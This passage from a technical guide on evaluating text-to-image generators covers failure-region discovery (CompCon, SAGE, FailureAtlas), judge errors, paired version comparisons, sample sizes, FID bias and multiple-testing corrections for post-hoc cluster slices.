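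GPT-4o helped invent the differences, searched for them and graded the answers, which could favour CompCon. The grading seems sound, though, because GPT-4o agreed with human graders almost as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.64 against 0.67, where 1 is perfect). Dunlap and colleagues' claim that CompCon still beats the baselines with smaller open models holds for describing the prompts, but CompCon's first-answer score for naming attributes dropped to 0.39, below VisDiff's 0.47.

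In comparisons of real models, CompCon found that PixArt tends to add flames to prompts about strong emotions and wet streets to prompts about loneliness or desolation in cities. SDXL-Lightning adds circular mandala designs to abstract prompts with cosmic themes, and it gives glasses to women but not men in prompts about office jobs. PixArt draws old men for traditional professions. For jobs in media and communication, Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws many more African American people than the model it was compared with.

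Many of these differences are in style or stereotype, but one is clearly a failure to follow the prompt. When prompts described abandoned or run-down places, SDXL-Lightning often left out the decay that PixArt showed.

### Testing a name on new images

A description such as "lonely scenes in cities" is a hypothesis about which prompts cause the difference. It can be impossible to test on a fixed collection of photographs because too few may match the description, as Johnson and colleagues found for some of theirs. A text-to-image model removes this limit because anyone can write new prompts that fit the description and generate the images.

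CompCon's first descriptions did badly on this test, often because they had latched onto single words in the starting prompts. These are the shares of new prompts that diverged in the first and last rounds:

| Attribute | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wet streets | 8% | 52% |
| Mandala designs | 12% | 76% |
| Decay | 8% | 44% |

With 25 prompts per round, the count for wet streets rose from 2 prompts to 13, or 52%. The true share for the last description could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 72%. If anything, it is probably below 52%, because the method keeps whichever description did best. Testing the last description on 100 new prompts would narrow the margin to about 10 percentage points either way and remove this bias.

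The new prompts should also come from someone who has seen only the description. In CompCon, the language model writes them in the same conversation that contains the old ones. Dunlap and colleagues found that this makes it easier to reach a good description but also makes the prompts less varied, so the description can be incomplete.

A high share isn't enough to confirm a name. If PixArt adds wet streets to half of all city scenes, "lonely scenes in cities" will have a high share even though loneliness has nothing to do with it. The evaluator should also test close alternatives, such as cheerful city scenes and lonely scenes in the countryside. The name is right if the share drops when either part is missing. A name can also be too narrow. "A lonely man in an alley at night" might score higher than "lonely scenes in cities" while missing most of the prompts that cause the problem. CompCon's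 score doesn't penalise this, because it measures only how many of the matching prompts diverge.

### Searching where failures are likely

CompCon needs a second model for comparison, but other methods search for prompts on which a single model fails. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, SAGE. It starts with a prompt such as "A photo of a cat". A language model proposes next words, and SAGE picks the one that seems most likely to make the cat disappear from the picture, as judged by image classifiers. It repeats this for up to ten words.

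Liu and colleagues counted a search as successful if more than 10 of 100 images from the final prompt were failures. By human judgement, 60% of their searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded, compared with 6% for a simpler method. The prompts their method found are ordinary. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually works, but when "fighting" replaces "and", 97% of the images have no cat. When the prompt has a cat "chasing" a dog, the cat is missing from 66% of the images.

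SAGE also searched the random numbers from which the model starts. It found neighbourhoods of these numbers that produced distorted pictures, or backgrounds without the requested object. So a region of failure can also lie in the random input, and grouping prompts would not reveal it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FailureAtlas*, search much more widely. They built a list of 758 objects and 437 attributes, which gives about 7.4 million sensible prompts with one object and up to two attributes. They generate 25 images per prompt, and a vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about what the images show. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, it counts as a failure.

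Two shortcuts make the search possible. If "dog" fails, the system skips "jumping dog" and every other prompt that adds to "dog", so no failure it reports contains a simpler failing prompt. A small network also learns from earlier results to predict which prompts will fail. Trying those first roughly doubled the speed at which the system found failures.

| Prompt | SD 1.5: tested | SD 1.5: failed | SDXL Turbo: tested | SDXL Turbo: failed |
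|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 758 | 162 | 758 | 91 |
| One attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 | 150,170 | 108,111 |
| Two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 | 889,487 | 331,740 |
| **Total** | **439,467** | **247,430** | **1,040,415** | **439,942** |

SDXL Turbo is the better model but has more failures in total, because SD 1.5 fails earlier in the search and the system then skips far more of its prompts. The totals also don't show how often users would see a failure, because the search targets failures and gives as much weight to "sitting zebra" as to "red car".

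The individual failures are more useful. SD 1.5 distorts the racket or shuttlecock when asked for badminton. SDXL Turbo draws a paper airplane instead of a paper helicopter, and a round cake instead of an oval one. Chen and colleagues also looked at a few cases from newer models. SD 3.5 Large Turbo often makes a pink tomato red, though it can make a purple one, and FLUX.1-dev often fails to draw a grey camera but can draw cameras in other colours. A benchmark that tests colours on a handful of objects would probably miss both failures.

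Chen and colleagues then compared SD 1.5's failures with a million samples from its training data. The objects and attributes it drew badly were, on average, rarer in those samples. This is evidence that missing data causes some of the failures. It doesn't explain all of them, because "badminton" and "sensor" failed despite being fairly common.

Many of the failures near the 80% line are uncertain. With 25 images, an object that the model draws correctly 85% of the time still has about a 16% chance of falling below the line. Because the system then skips every prompt built on that object, one unlucky result can hide many real failures among the skipped prompts. The search also requires many images, about 11 million for SD 1.5 alone. A developer who needs only a sample of failures can stop early, since finding the first 10,000 failures among prompts with two attributes took about 12,500 prompts.

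### When the judge is wrong in one region

An automatic judge can be accurate on average but poor at one kind of picture, and its errors then look like a weakness of the generator. Suppose a generator gets 90% of images right both for single objects and for counting. The judge passes 5% of the bad images in both groups, but it passes 98% of the good single objects and only 75% of the good counting images. The measured success rates are

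0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.887 for single objects, and

0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.680 for counting.

The entire gap of 21 percentage points comes from the judge. Generating more images would only make the false result look more certain.

Active search makes this worse because it seeks out whatever the judge rejects. When Liu and colleagues used a set of standard classifiers as the judge, only 13 of 40 failures were real. In the rest, the classifiers had overlooked an object. When they added a classifier trained on object outlines, which is less easily misled by unusual textures, 31 of 40 were real.

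FailureAtlas's judge agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes. Some attributes, such as temperature and atmosphere, are hard for anyone to see in a picture. If the judge is unreliable on one attribute, the error can recur with hundreds of objects, so a single weakness may account for many of the reported failures. Judge error might also explain the reported failures on "sensor", since sensors have no typical appearance.

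The audit of GenEval's judge in *EPIC* provides direct evidence that such errors are uneven. GPT-5.5 overturned 71% of the failures on colour prompts but 87% of the rest, so a failure was about twice as likely to be real if the prompt was about colour. *DynEval* (2026) reports errors in the other direction, where popular evaluation methods often give distorted images high scores. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) applies active search to the type of model that serves as a judge. It trains one model to generate questions that another gets wrong, and found 11 kinds of weakness that the other search methods had missed.

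One precaution is to divide the judging between models. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), GPT-5.4-Pro writes the criteria for each image and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview applies them without being told which system made the image. This limits favouritism, but it doesn't help with images that the scoring model can't interpret correctly.

The more reliable remedy is to have people check a random sample from each region, including images that the judge passed. Hayes and colleagues did this for all of their more than 3,750 images, so they could grade the judges as well as the generators. A sample is enough to correct a score. If the judge passes a share a of the good images in a region and a share b of the bad ones, then

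true success rate = (measured rate − b)/(a − b).

For the counting images above, this gives (0.68 − 0.05)/(0.75 − 0.05) = 0.90. The evaluator has to estimate a and b separately for each region, because using the single-object values for counting would give 0.68 and leave the false gap in place.

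## Comparing two model versions region by region

*PromptRL*, a 2026 paper on training text-to-image models, includes scores for an update that improved a model on average but made it worse at one set of prompts. *PromptRL* (2026) lists results for Qwen-Image, an open model, and its successor Qwen-Image-2512. Three of the scores measure how accurately the model writes text that the prompt asks for, each on a different set of prompts:

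| Score | Qwen-Image | Qwen-Image-2512 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 23.05 | 23.16 |
| HPS | 30.40 | 30.79 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.53 | 3.40 |
| Text accuracy, OCR-1k | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Text accuracy, TMDB | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Text accuracy, OpenLib | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The mean of the three text scores rose from 0.793 to 0.800, and two of the three preference scores also rose, but accuracy on OpenLib fell by 7 points. The table has no error bars, but with 200 independent prompts the standard error of the OpenLib gap would be at most 0.03, so the fall would probably be real. With only 50, the standard error could be as high as 0.06, and the fall could easily be due to chance.

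Some drops are clearly too small to matter. In *AR-GRPO* (2025), fine-tuning raised a model's GenEval score from 0.306 to 0.324, while its scores for position and colour binding each dropped by 0.002. GenEval has about 90 prompts per category, so each drop is equivalent to less than one prompt.

### A procedure

An evaluator who wants to catch a local regression can plan the comparison like this:

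1. Fix the regions before generating any images. They can be types of prompt, or clusters of real images whose centres stay the same for both versions.
2. Fix the prompts, the scores, the number of images and the smallest fall worth acting on.
3. Give both versions the same prompts, and the same random seeds if a seed produces the same starting noise in both.
4. Score all the images in the same way, without telling the judges which version made them.
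5. For each region, report the average difference between the versions with a confidence interval.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) follows most of these steps. It compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to pass GenEval's automatic checks. Bhatnagar wrote down the settings, the sample size and the main test before generating any test images. On 398 new prompts, fine-tuning raised the share of correct images from 41.2% to 68.0%, as measured by two automatic judges.

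The study's main question was whether the original model could match the fine-tuned one if it drew 16 images per prompt and a vision-language model picked the best. In human judgments, the original was still 5.5 points behind a single image from the fine-tuned model. On the 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object left of another, it was 36.7 points behind (95% interval 25.3 to 48.1). On the other 319, it was 2.2 points ahead, with an interval that included zero. A second check on newly drawn images gave almost the same split.

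The overall gap of 5.5 points therefore depends on the mix of prompts. It would be about 17 points if half the prompts specified a position, and zero if only 6% did.

The automatic judges mismeasured the gap because their errors differed between the versions. The judge based on an object detector passed 89.7% of the fine-tuned model's correct images but only 78.9% of the original's, and measured a gap of 10.8 points. Reinforcement learning had trained the fine-tuned model to score well on a judge of the same type. The other judge, a vision-language model, scored the original 0.5 points higher. To correct a judge's scores, an evaluator needs separate error rates for each version as well as each region.

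Testing more than one wording of each prompt also helps. In *PromptRL*'s tests, a model fine-tuned in the same way scored 0.92 on GenEval, and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.58. When another model paraphrased the prompts, the scores were 0.81 and 0.63, so the lead fell from 0.34 to 0.18.

### Why pairing reduces noise

Some prompts are hard for any model. If two versions are tested on different prompts, one of them may get more of the hard ones by luck. Using the same prompts for both removes this source of noise. With n pairs of images, the variance of the average difference is

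(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)/n.

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two versions' scores, and ρ is the correlation between paired scores. The more the versions succeed and fail on the same prompts, the higher ρ is and the less noise remains.

In Bhatnagar's first human check, people gave the two images different verdicts on 96 of the 398 prompts. The fine-tuned model was right on 59 of these and the original on 37. The fine-tuned model's success rate was therefore (59 − 37)/398, or 5.5 points, higher, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 10.3. If the same success rates had come from two separate sets of 398 prompts, the interval would have been about −0.6 to 11.7, which is inconclusive.

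For pass/fail scores, McNemar's test uses only the cases where one version passes and the other fails. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 59 to 37 would happen about 3% of the time.

The images in that check shared a prompt but not a seed. Also sharing the seed can help when one version was fine-tuned from the other, because the same starting noise often leads to a similar composition. Bhatnagar matched both and found that fine-tuning corrected 51.7% of the images that the original got wrong and broke 7.7% of those it got right. These figures imply that pairing reduced the variance by about 43%, compared with about 39% when only the prompts matched. The two comparisons differ in other ways, but most of the benefit seems to come from matching the prompts.

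If the two versions have different architectures, the same seed may produce unrelated pictures, in which case matching the seeds does no harm but doesn't reduce the noise. Pairing can also fail when the regions are clusters of images, because the old version's image for a seed may be in the face paint cluster while the new version's is in a different one.

Generating many images from a few prompts adds less information than it seems to. Suppose a region has 10 prompts with 20 pairs of images each, and the differences within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 pairs carry as much information as 200/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 30, independent pairs. Bhatnagar accounts for this with a bootstrap over prompts, which draws whole prompts at random with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's images, and recalculates the difference. This is repeated many times, and the interval is the middle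 95% of the results.

### How many images a region needs

Suppose a region's success rate falls from p₁ to p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a test at the 5% level, an evaluator who doesn't pair the images needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

images per version in that region. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which is called the power. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.80, this is 7.84 × 0.25/0.01 = 196. Smaller falls need far more images, with about 680 for a fall to 0.85 and 3,800 for a fall to 0.88. Pairing reduces the number. If ρ is 0.4, 121 pairs are enough to detect the fall from 0.90 to 0.80.

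All of these images must be in the region. If the region holds 0.5% of the output, an evaluator who samples at random needs to generate about 39,000 images per version (196/0.005). Bhatnagar's model takes 1.75 seconds per image on an A100 GPU, so generating them would take about 19 hours per version.

When a prompt or a class label defines the region, the evaluator can request more images of it. For example, the evaluator could generate 200 images from the rare region and 2,000 from everywhere else, for a total of 2,200 instead of 39,000. The rare region would then make up 9% of the sample, so the evaluator has to weight each region's average by its real share when computing the overall score.

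If the rare region averages 0.80 and the rest 0.90, the plain average of the 2,200 images is 0.891. The correct overall score weights each region by its share of prompts, which gives 0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.90 = 0.8995. These shares can come from a record of what users ask for. An evaluator can also reuse the same images to calculate the overall score for a different mix of prompts. When Bhatnagar reweighted the results to GenEval's mix, the main gap measured by the automatic judges changed only from 9.3 to 9.2 points.

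An evaluator can't request images from a region that is visible only in the finished picture, such as face paint from a generator that takes no prompt. The evaluator then has to generate all 39,000 images, but can sort them into clusters automatically and have people judge only the 200 or so in the region. Judging all of them would be a lot of work, since the three people in Bhatnagar's study made only 6,371 labels altogether. Checking many regions at once requires more images in each, because correcting for multiple tests makes the significance threshold stricter.

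### Why small regions look worse on FID

These sample sizes are for per-image scores. FID has the further problem that it is biased upward in small samples. The average of N random embeddings always differs somewhat from the true average, and FID squares the difference, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. If C is the covariance of the generated embeddings and the reference set is fixed, the mean term of FID is too high by Tr(C)/N on average. The covariance term adds more bias.

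*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that the total bias is approximately K/N, where N is the number of images and K is a constant that depends on the generator. The FIDs that Chen measured between sets of real CIFAR-10 images fit this well. They were 24.3 with 2,000 images and 1.99 with 25,000, and multiplying each by its number of images gives nearly the same result (48,600 and 49,750).

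This bias can make a change in frequency look like a loss of quality. Suppose K is 10,000 in some cluster, and the old version puts 500 images there while the new one puts 250. The bias, roughly K divided by the number of images, rises from about 20 to about 40, so the cluster's FID rises by about 20 even if the images are just as good.

Using the same number of images for both versions doesn't fully solve the problem, because K can differ between them. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs with identical architectures and found that the number of images affected which one had the better FID. *Demystifying MMD GANs* gives an artificial example in which FID reliably ranks two models in the wrong order even with 50,000 images. The bias in the mean term is also smaller for a generator with less variety, because it grows with Tr(C), the generator's total variance. A version that has partly collapsed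 may therefore get a smaller penalty than one that hasn't.

Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to compute FID at several sample sizes N, plot it against 1/N, and extend the line to 1/N = 0. They tested this with 50,000 images. It would probably work badly in a cluster of 200 images, which is too few to estimate the covariance well.

A bootstrap interval for the change in FID shows how much of the change could be sampling noise, though it doesn't remove the bias either. *Q-Drift* (2026) presents a method for improving models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory, and reports these intervals for seven settings. FID improved in all seven, but for one model, FLUX.1-dev, the interval included zero.

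KID is safer in small regions because its estimate is unbiased. *Demystifying MMD GANs* also used KID to compare versions of a model during training. At regular intervals, a statistical test checked whether the current version was closer to the real images than the version from 20,000 training steps earlier. If three tests in a row didn't show an improvement, the training program halved the learning rate. But an unbiased score can still miss real changes. In one of Chen's tests with 100 embeddings in each set, KID detected a loss of variety in fewer than a quarter of trials, even when the embeddings had shrunk by 25%.

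Per-image scores are usually easier to work with, but they can't detect a loss of variety at all. One solution is to measure variety separately for each prompt, so that each prompt provides one number that can be paired. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, generate ten images per prompt and subtract their average cosine similarity from 1. They studied distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns to imitate a slower "teacher". Their student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium takes 4 steps instead of 28:

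| Score | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.52 | 22.65 |
| HPS | 0.290 | 0.309 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.33 | 5.61 |
| Variety within a prompt | 0.269 | 0.214 |
| FID | 32.15 | 37.38 |

The student scores better on all three averages of per-image scores, but its images for the same prompt are less varied. Because both models started from the same noise, Tang and colleagues could also find where the student lost variety. When they replaced only the student's first step with the teacher's, variety rose for 98 of 100 prompts.

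People can judge variety region by region too. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) ask about one concept and one kind of variation at a time, such as the colour of apples, and compare models with binomial tests. For example, if 15 of 20 people say the old version's apples vary more, the p-value is 0.04.

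### Intervals from the models' own probabilities

Some generators, including certain diffusion models, make it possible to calculate how probable a given image is. For these, Gao, Sun and Su (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, construct an interval for the difference between two models. They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of real images, p, and each model's distribution, p₁ or p₂. The divergence for a single model is hard to estimate because nobody knows p. But p appears in both divergences in the same way, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

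KL(p, p₂) − KL(p, p₁) = average of [log p₁(y) − log p₂(y)] over real images y.

The evaluator computes this difference for each held-out real image, averages the results, and calculates an ordinary confidence interval from their spread. A positive value favours model 1. For models that take prompts, the evaluator uses the probability of each image given its prompt. Gao and colleagues add a correction for skewed data when there are about 100 images or fewer.

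One test compared two versions of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, which took 50 and 100 steps per image. Their FIDs were close, at 4.67 and 4.16 respectively. The 90% interval for the 50-step version's relative score was −17.40 to −16.63, which clearly favours 100 steps. An interval based on KID included zero.

Each real image has its own difference, so the evaluator can also average the differences within a region. For a region with 1% of the test images, the interval would be about ten times wider than for the full test set. If the differences there were similar, the result would be roughly −17 ± 4, which still excludes zero.

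The method can't be used with most GANs, or with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. A model that gives real images a high probability also doesn't necessarily generate good ones. When Gao and colleagues compared two older types of model with the 100-step diffusion model, one scored about −8,500 and the other about −133,000, but the one with the lower score had a much better FID (83 against 176, where lower is better).

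A region's score also depends on both how often the model makes that type of picture and what those pictures look like. If the new version makes the type half as often but otherwise in the same way, the probability of every real image of that type halves, and the region's score falls by log 2, or 0.69.

### Worse images or fewer of them

With per-image scores, an evaluator can separate a change in quality from a change in frequency. Let w be a region's share of the output and q its average score. If Δ means the new value minus the old one, and a bar means the average of the two, then

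change in the overall average = Σ w̄Δq + Σ q̄Δw.

The first sum is the effect of images getting better or worse within regions. The second is the effect of the model making more of some types of image and fewer of others.

Suppose painted faces fall from 10% of the output to 4%, and their average score falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The average for all other images stays at 0.90. The overall average rises from 0.86 to 0.88. The quality part is 0.07 × (−0.10) = −0.007, and the share part is 0.45 × (−0.06) + 0.90 × 0.06 = +0.027. The new version is worse at painted faces and no better at anything else, but its overall average rises because it makes fewer painted faces.

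If the regions are types of prompt, the evaluator sets the shares, so the second sum is zero. But the mix of images can still change for a prompt that leaves details open, such as "a photo of a doctor".

Fine-tuning an image generator to raise a preference score can change the mix of faces it generates. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 40 attributes of faces one at a time and found that attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of five preference models. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise one of these scores, HPSv2.1, and the faces it generated became noticeably younger and more female. An evaluator who used HPSv2.1 to compare the two versions could count this change as an improvement in quality.

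The same bias can also raise the score for one type of prompt while making the images stop matching the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted each image's starting noise to increase its HPSv2.1 score. The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, but the faces' predicted attractiveness also rose, from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

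Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, adjusted the starting noise in the same way and compared each picture before and after. When they used HPS or ImageReward, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as White afterwards, although the prompts didn't mention race. These experiments changed single images, not the model, but the same comparison works for two model versions that share seeds. The evaluator can count how many images move from each region to every other region. Comparing only the totals would miss some of these moves, because a region's share stays the same if 100 images leave it and 100 others enter.

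## Why a slice chosen after the fact can mislead

Suppose an evaluator divides 50,000 generated images into 250 clusters of 200 and marks each image as a pass or a fail. Suppose also that the generator is equally good at everything, with a true pass rate of 90% in every cluster. The measured rates will still vary, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. As with NDB, about 5% of the clusters, or about a dozen, will differ from 90% at the 5% significance level by chance. The worst will show a pass rate of about 84%.

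When an evaluator singles out the worst cluster after seeing the scores, that cluster is a *post-hoc slice*. Suppose it happens to contain street signs, and a z-test gives a p-value of 0.005. This may seem to show that the generator is bad at street signs, but the p-value is only right for a cluster chosen beforehand. With 250 clusters, the probability that at least one scores 84% or lower by chance is 74%.

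The evaluator also gets the size of the problem wrong, reporting a shortfall of 6 points when the true shortfall is zero. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, call this a Type M error (for magnitude) and note that it is more likely when estimates are noisy. If the evaluator divided the same images into 1,000 smaller clusters of 50, the worst would score about 74%. Ordinary error bars don't help, because they also assume that nobody picked the cluster for its score. In the example with 250 clusters, the usual 95% interval for the worst one would miss the true rate about 98% of the time.

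Evaluators also make many choices before they get a list of clusters. Ravel, by Assogba and colleagues, offers three numbers of clusters and five measures. With two embeddings, that gives 17,500 cluster scores, of which 875 would differ at the 5% level by chance. Many of these scores overlap, so they aren't 17,500 independent chances to be wrong. Someone who changes the settings until a cluster stands out has made far more comparisons than the final chart shows. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how this happens in neuroscience, where researchers can alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months until they lose track of which came first.

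### Choosing and testing with the same images

An evaluator can correct for multiple comparisons and still be misled if the scores helped define the slice. Suppose 1,000 pictures of dogs have a pass rate of 90%. The evaluator looks through the 100 failures, notices several dogs next to fences, and assembles a slice of 30 similar pictures, 9 of which failed. The slice's pass rate is 70%, but this may be only because the evaluator started from the failures and left out other fence pictures that passed. Slice discovery algorithms that use a model's errors, such as Domino, can introduce the same bias.

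In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) define circular analysis, or double dipping, as using the same data to select something and then to test it, when the test isn't independent of the selection. They demonstrated the problem with brain scans of people doing one of two tasks while looking at pictures of objects. They used all the data to pick the points in the brain where activity differed between conditions, and only then split the data into one half for training a classifier and another for testing it.

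The classifier predicted both the task and the type of object from brain scans with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But it did just as well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers, because they had used the test half of the data to pick which points to analyze. When they picked the points without the test half, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real scans, accuracy dropped to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object. So the object finding was real, but the task finding came entirely from the selection. An evaluator who finds a bad cluster using all the images and then checks it on a random half of them makes the same mistake.

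A slice chosen after the fact can mislead even if strict statistics were used to select it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, properly correcting for multiple tests, and then used the same data to compare A with B. The second comparison showed a difference at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, although none existed. Points where A was high by chance were more likely to be selected, which made A look higher than B.

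Suppose an evaluator picks the clusters where the old version of a generator does worst compared with real photographs, then uses the same scores to test whether a new version does better there. This selection favors clusters where the old version scored badly partly by chance. Because the test reuses those scores, the new version will tend to look better even if the two are equally good.

Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't think all 57 were wrong in their main claims, since some distortions were small and some didn't affect the conclusion.

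### Testing whether two clusters differ

K-means separates images by their embeddings, so two clusters will have different average embeddings even if there is only one kind of image. An evaluator therefore can't use that difference as evidence that the clusters contain different kinds of image.

If 100 images each have one number drawn from the same bell curve with standard deviation 1, k-means with two clusters splits them roughly in the middle. The averages of the two halves are about 1.6 apart, while the standard error of an ordinary test is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. The z-score is therefore about 8, and the test finds a false difference practically every time instead of the intended 5% of the time.

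*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) develops a test that accounts for the clustering when clusters are formed by repeated merging, and *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) does the same for k-means. Both assume that each observation is its own true mean plus random noise. The null hypothesis is that the average of these true means is the same in the two clusters that the algorithm found.

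Gao and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of pure noise, formed three clusters in each, and tested a random pair of clusters for a difference. They describe the ordinary test as "extremely anti-conservative", meaning it reports false differences far too often. Chen and Witten got the same result for k-means, with between 2 and 100 numbers per observation. Both papers show the problem in plots of the p-values but don't give an error rate. The corrected tests gave p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no real difference.

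Gao and colleagues took 600 immune cells of one type and divided them into three clusters by their gene activity. For every pair of clusters, the ordinary p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. With cells of three different types, the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷, so the corrected test can still find large differences. Chen and Witten divided 1,500 images of handwritten zeros into six clusters. The ordinary p-values were again tiny for every pair. Most of the corrected ones were not small, and those that were mostly belonged to pairs whose average images looked quite different.

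The corrected test calculates how often noise would produce a difference this large among datasets that give the same clusters. It moves the two clusters closer together or further apart and checks at which distances the algorithm would still find them. In one example, the clusters were 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have found the same ones at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares 4 only with the differences of 2.8 or more that noise could produce. For k-means, Chen and Witten also require every intermediate step of the algorithm to be the same, to make the calculation manageable.

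This approach assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, the observations are independent, and the variance is known, though in practice both papers estimate it. The first assumption is doubtful for image embeddings, which are often skewed with several peaks. The choice of which pair of clusters to test also can't depend on the data, so an evaluator can't pick the two that look most different. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the method to test several clusters together.

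The correction can also miss real differences. When Gao and colleagues clustered penguins by bill and flipper length, three pairs of clusters from different species had corrected p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71, although the clusters looked far apart.

A comparison between clusters can mislead when the score comes from the same numbers that formed the clusters. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) provides a corrected test for one of those numbers at a time. An evaluator who compares pass rates usually doesn't need such a correction. If people judge the images and the clustering doesn't use their judgments, a generator that is equally good everywhere has the same expected pass rate in every cluster, wherever the boundaries fall. Comparing real and generated images within one cluster is also safe if the clustering didn't use the labels that mark images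 as real or generated, as in Ravel. The evaluator can then test the difference by shuffling those labels within the cluster, as ZID does for a whole set.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction for many tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 250 clusters, a p-value has to be below 0.05/250 = 0.0002. A cluster of 200 images would have to score about 82% or lower to count as a finding, so the street signs at 84% no longer qualify. The chance of at least one false alarm among the 250 clusters is then about 5%.

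Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported clusters below, say, 5%. The evaluator usually sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/250, and reports the first k clusters. In the opening example, the 12th smallest p-value would be about 0.048, above its limit of 0.0024, so this method wouldn't report the dozen chance findings either.

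The two methods differ more when some clusters are really worse. Suppose 25 of the 250 clusters have a true pass rate of 85% and the other 225 have 90%. The evaluator tests each against 90% and reports the ones that are significantly lower. On average, the results would be roughly:

| Method | Bad clusters found (of 25) | False alarms (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15 | 6 |
| False discovery rate | 6 | fewer than 1 |
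| Bonferroni | 3 or 4 | fewer than 1 |

Both corrections remove nearly all the false alarms, but they also miss most of the bad clusters. Gelman and colleagues show a milder version of this with real data from a programme for premature babies at eight sites. Without correction, the programme had a significant effect at seven sites. Controlling the false discovery rate left six, and the Bonferroni correction left five.

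Some systems test slices one after another, with no total fixed in advance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduces Slice Finder, which uses a method called alpha-investing. The system starts with a budget for false alarms, uses some of it on each test, and gains some back whenever it makes a discovery.

These guarantees apply to the full list of findings. If a method reports twenty clusters and the evaluator publishes only the five most interesting, the share of false alarms among those five can be higher than 5%. *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011) solves this by letting the researcher pick any set of findings and then calculating how many of them could be false.

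Suppose there are three suspicious clusters, showing hands, microphones and hats. The evaluator tests each cluster, each pair, and all three together. The null hypothesis for each group is that no cluster in it is worse than average, and the method rejects it only if the tests reject both that group and every larger group containing it. If the tests reject hands alone, all three pairs, and the full group, the evaluator can be 95% confident that hands are a real problem and that at least one of the other two is as well, without knowing which. That confidence level holds whichever clusters the evaluator chooses to report afterwards.

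The list of possible clusters has to exist beforehand, though, so the method doesn't cover someone who keeps changing the embedding. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) adds that the method's power is good for a few dozen hypotheses but declines as the number grows into the hundreds. The method would therefore suit a benchmark with 20 prompt types better than a chart of 250 clusters.

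### Shrinking the estimates

Bonferroni makes it harder to call the street signs a failure, but the evaluator's best estimate for them is still 84%. Shrinkage changes the estimate itself by moving it towards the overall average:

new estimate = overall rate + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (measured rate − overall rate)

Here s is the standard error of the cluster's measured rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across clusters. The evaluator estimates τ from how much more the measured rates vary than chance would explain. In the opening example, chance could explain all of the variation, so τ is close to zero and every estimate moves to about 90%.

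If τ is 3 points, the fraction for a cluster of 200 images is 9/(9 + 4.5), or two thirds, so a measured 84% becomes 86%. For a cluster of 50 images, the fraction is one third, so 84% becomes 88%. Small clusters move further towards the average, which makes sense because their extreme scores are more likely to be due to chance.

Gelman and colleagues prefer this to correcting p-values. They argue that true differences are rarely exactly zero, so the chance of a false alarm when the true difference is zero isn't the main concern. This makes sense for image generators, since nobody expects a generator to be exactly as good at hands as at skies, and an evaluator mostly wants to know how much worse the hands are.

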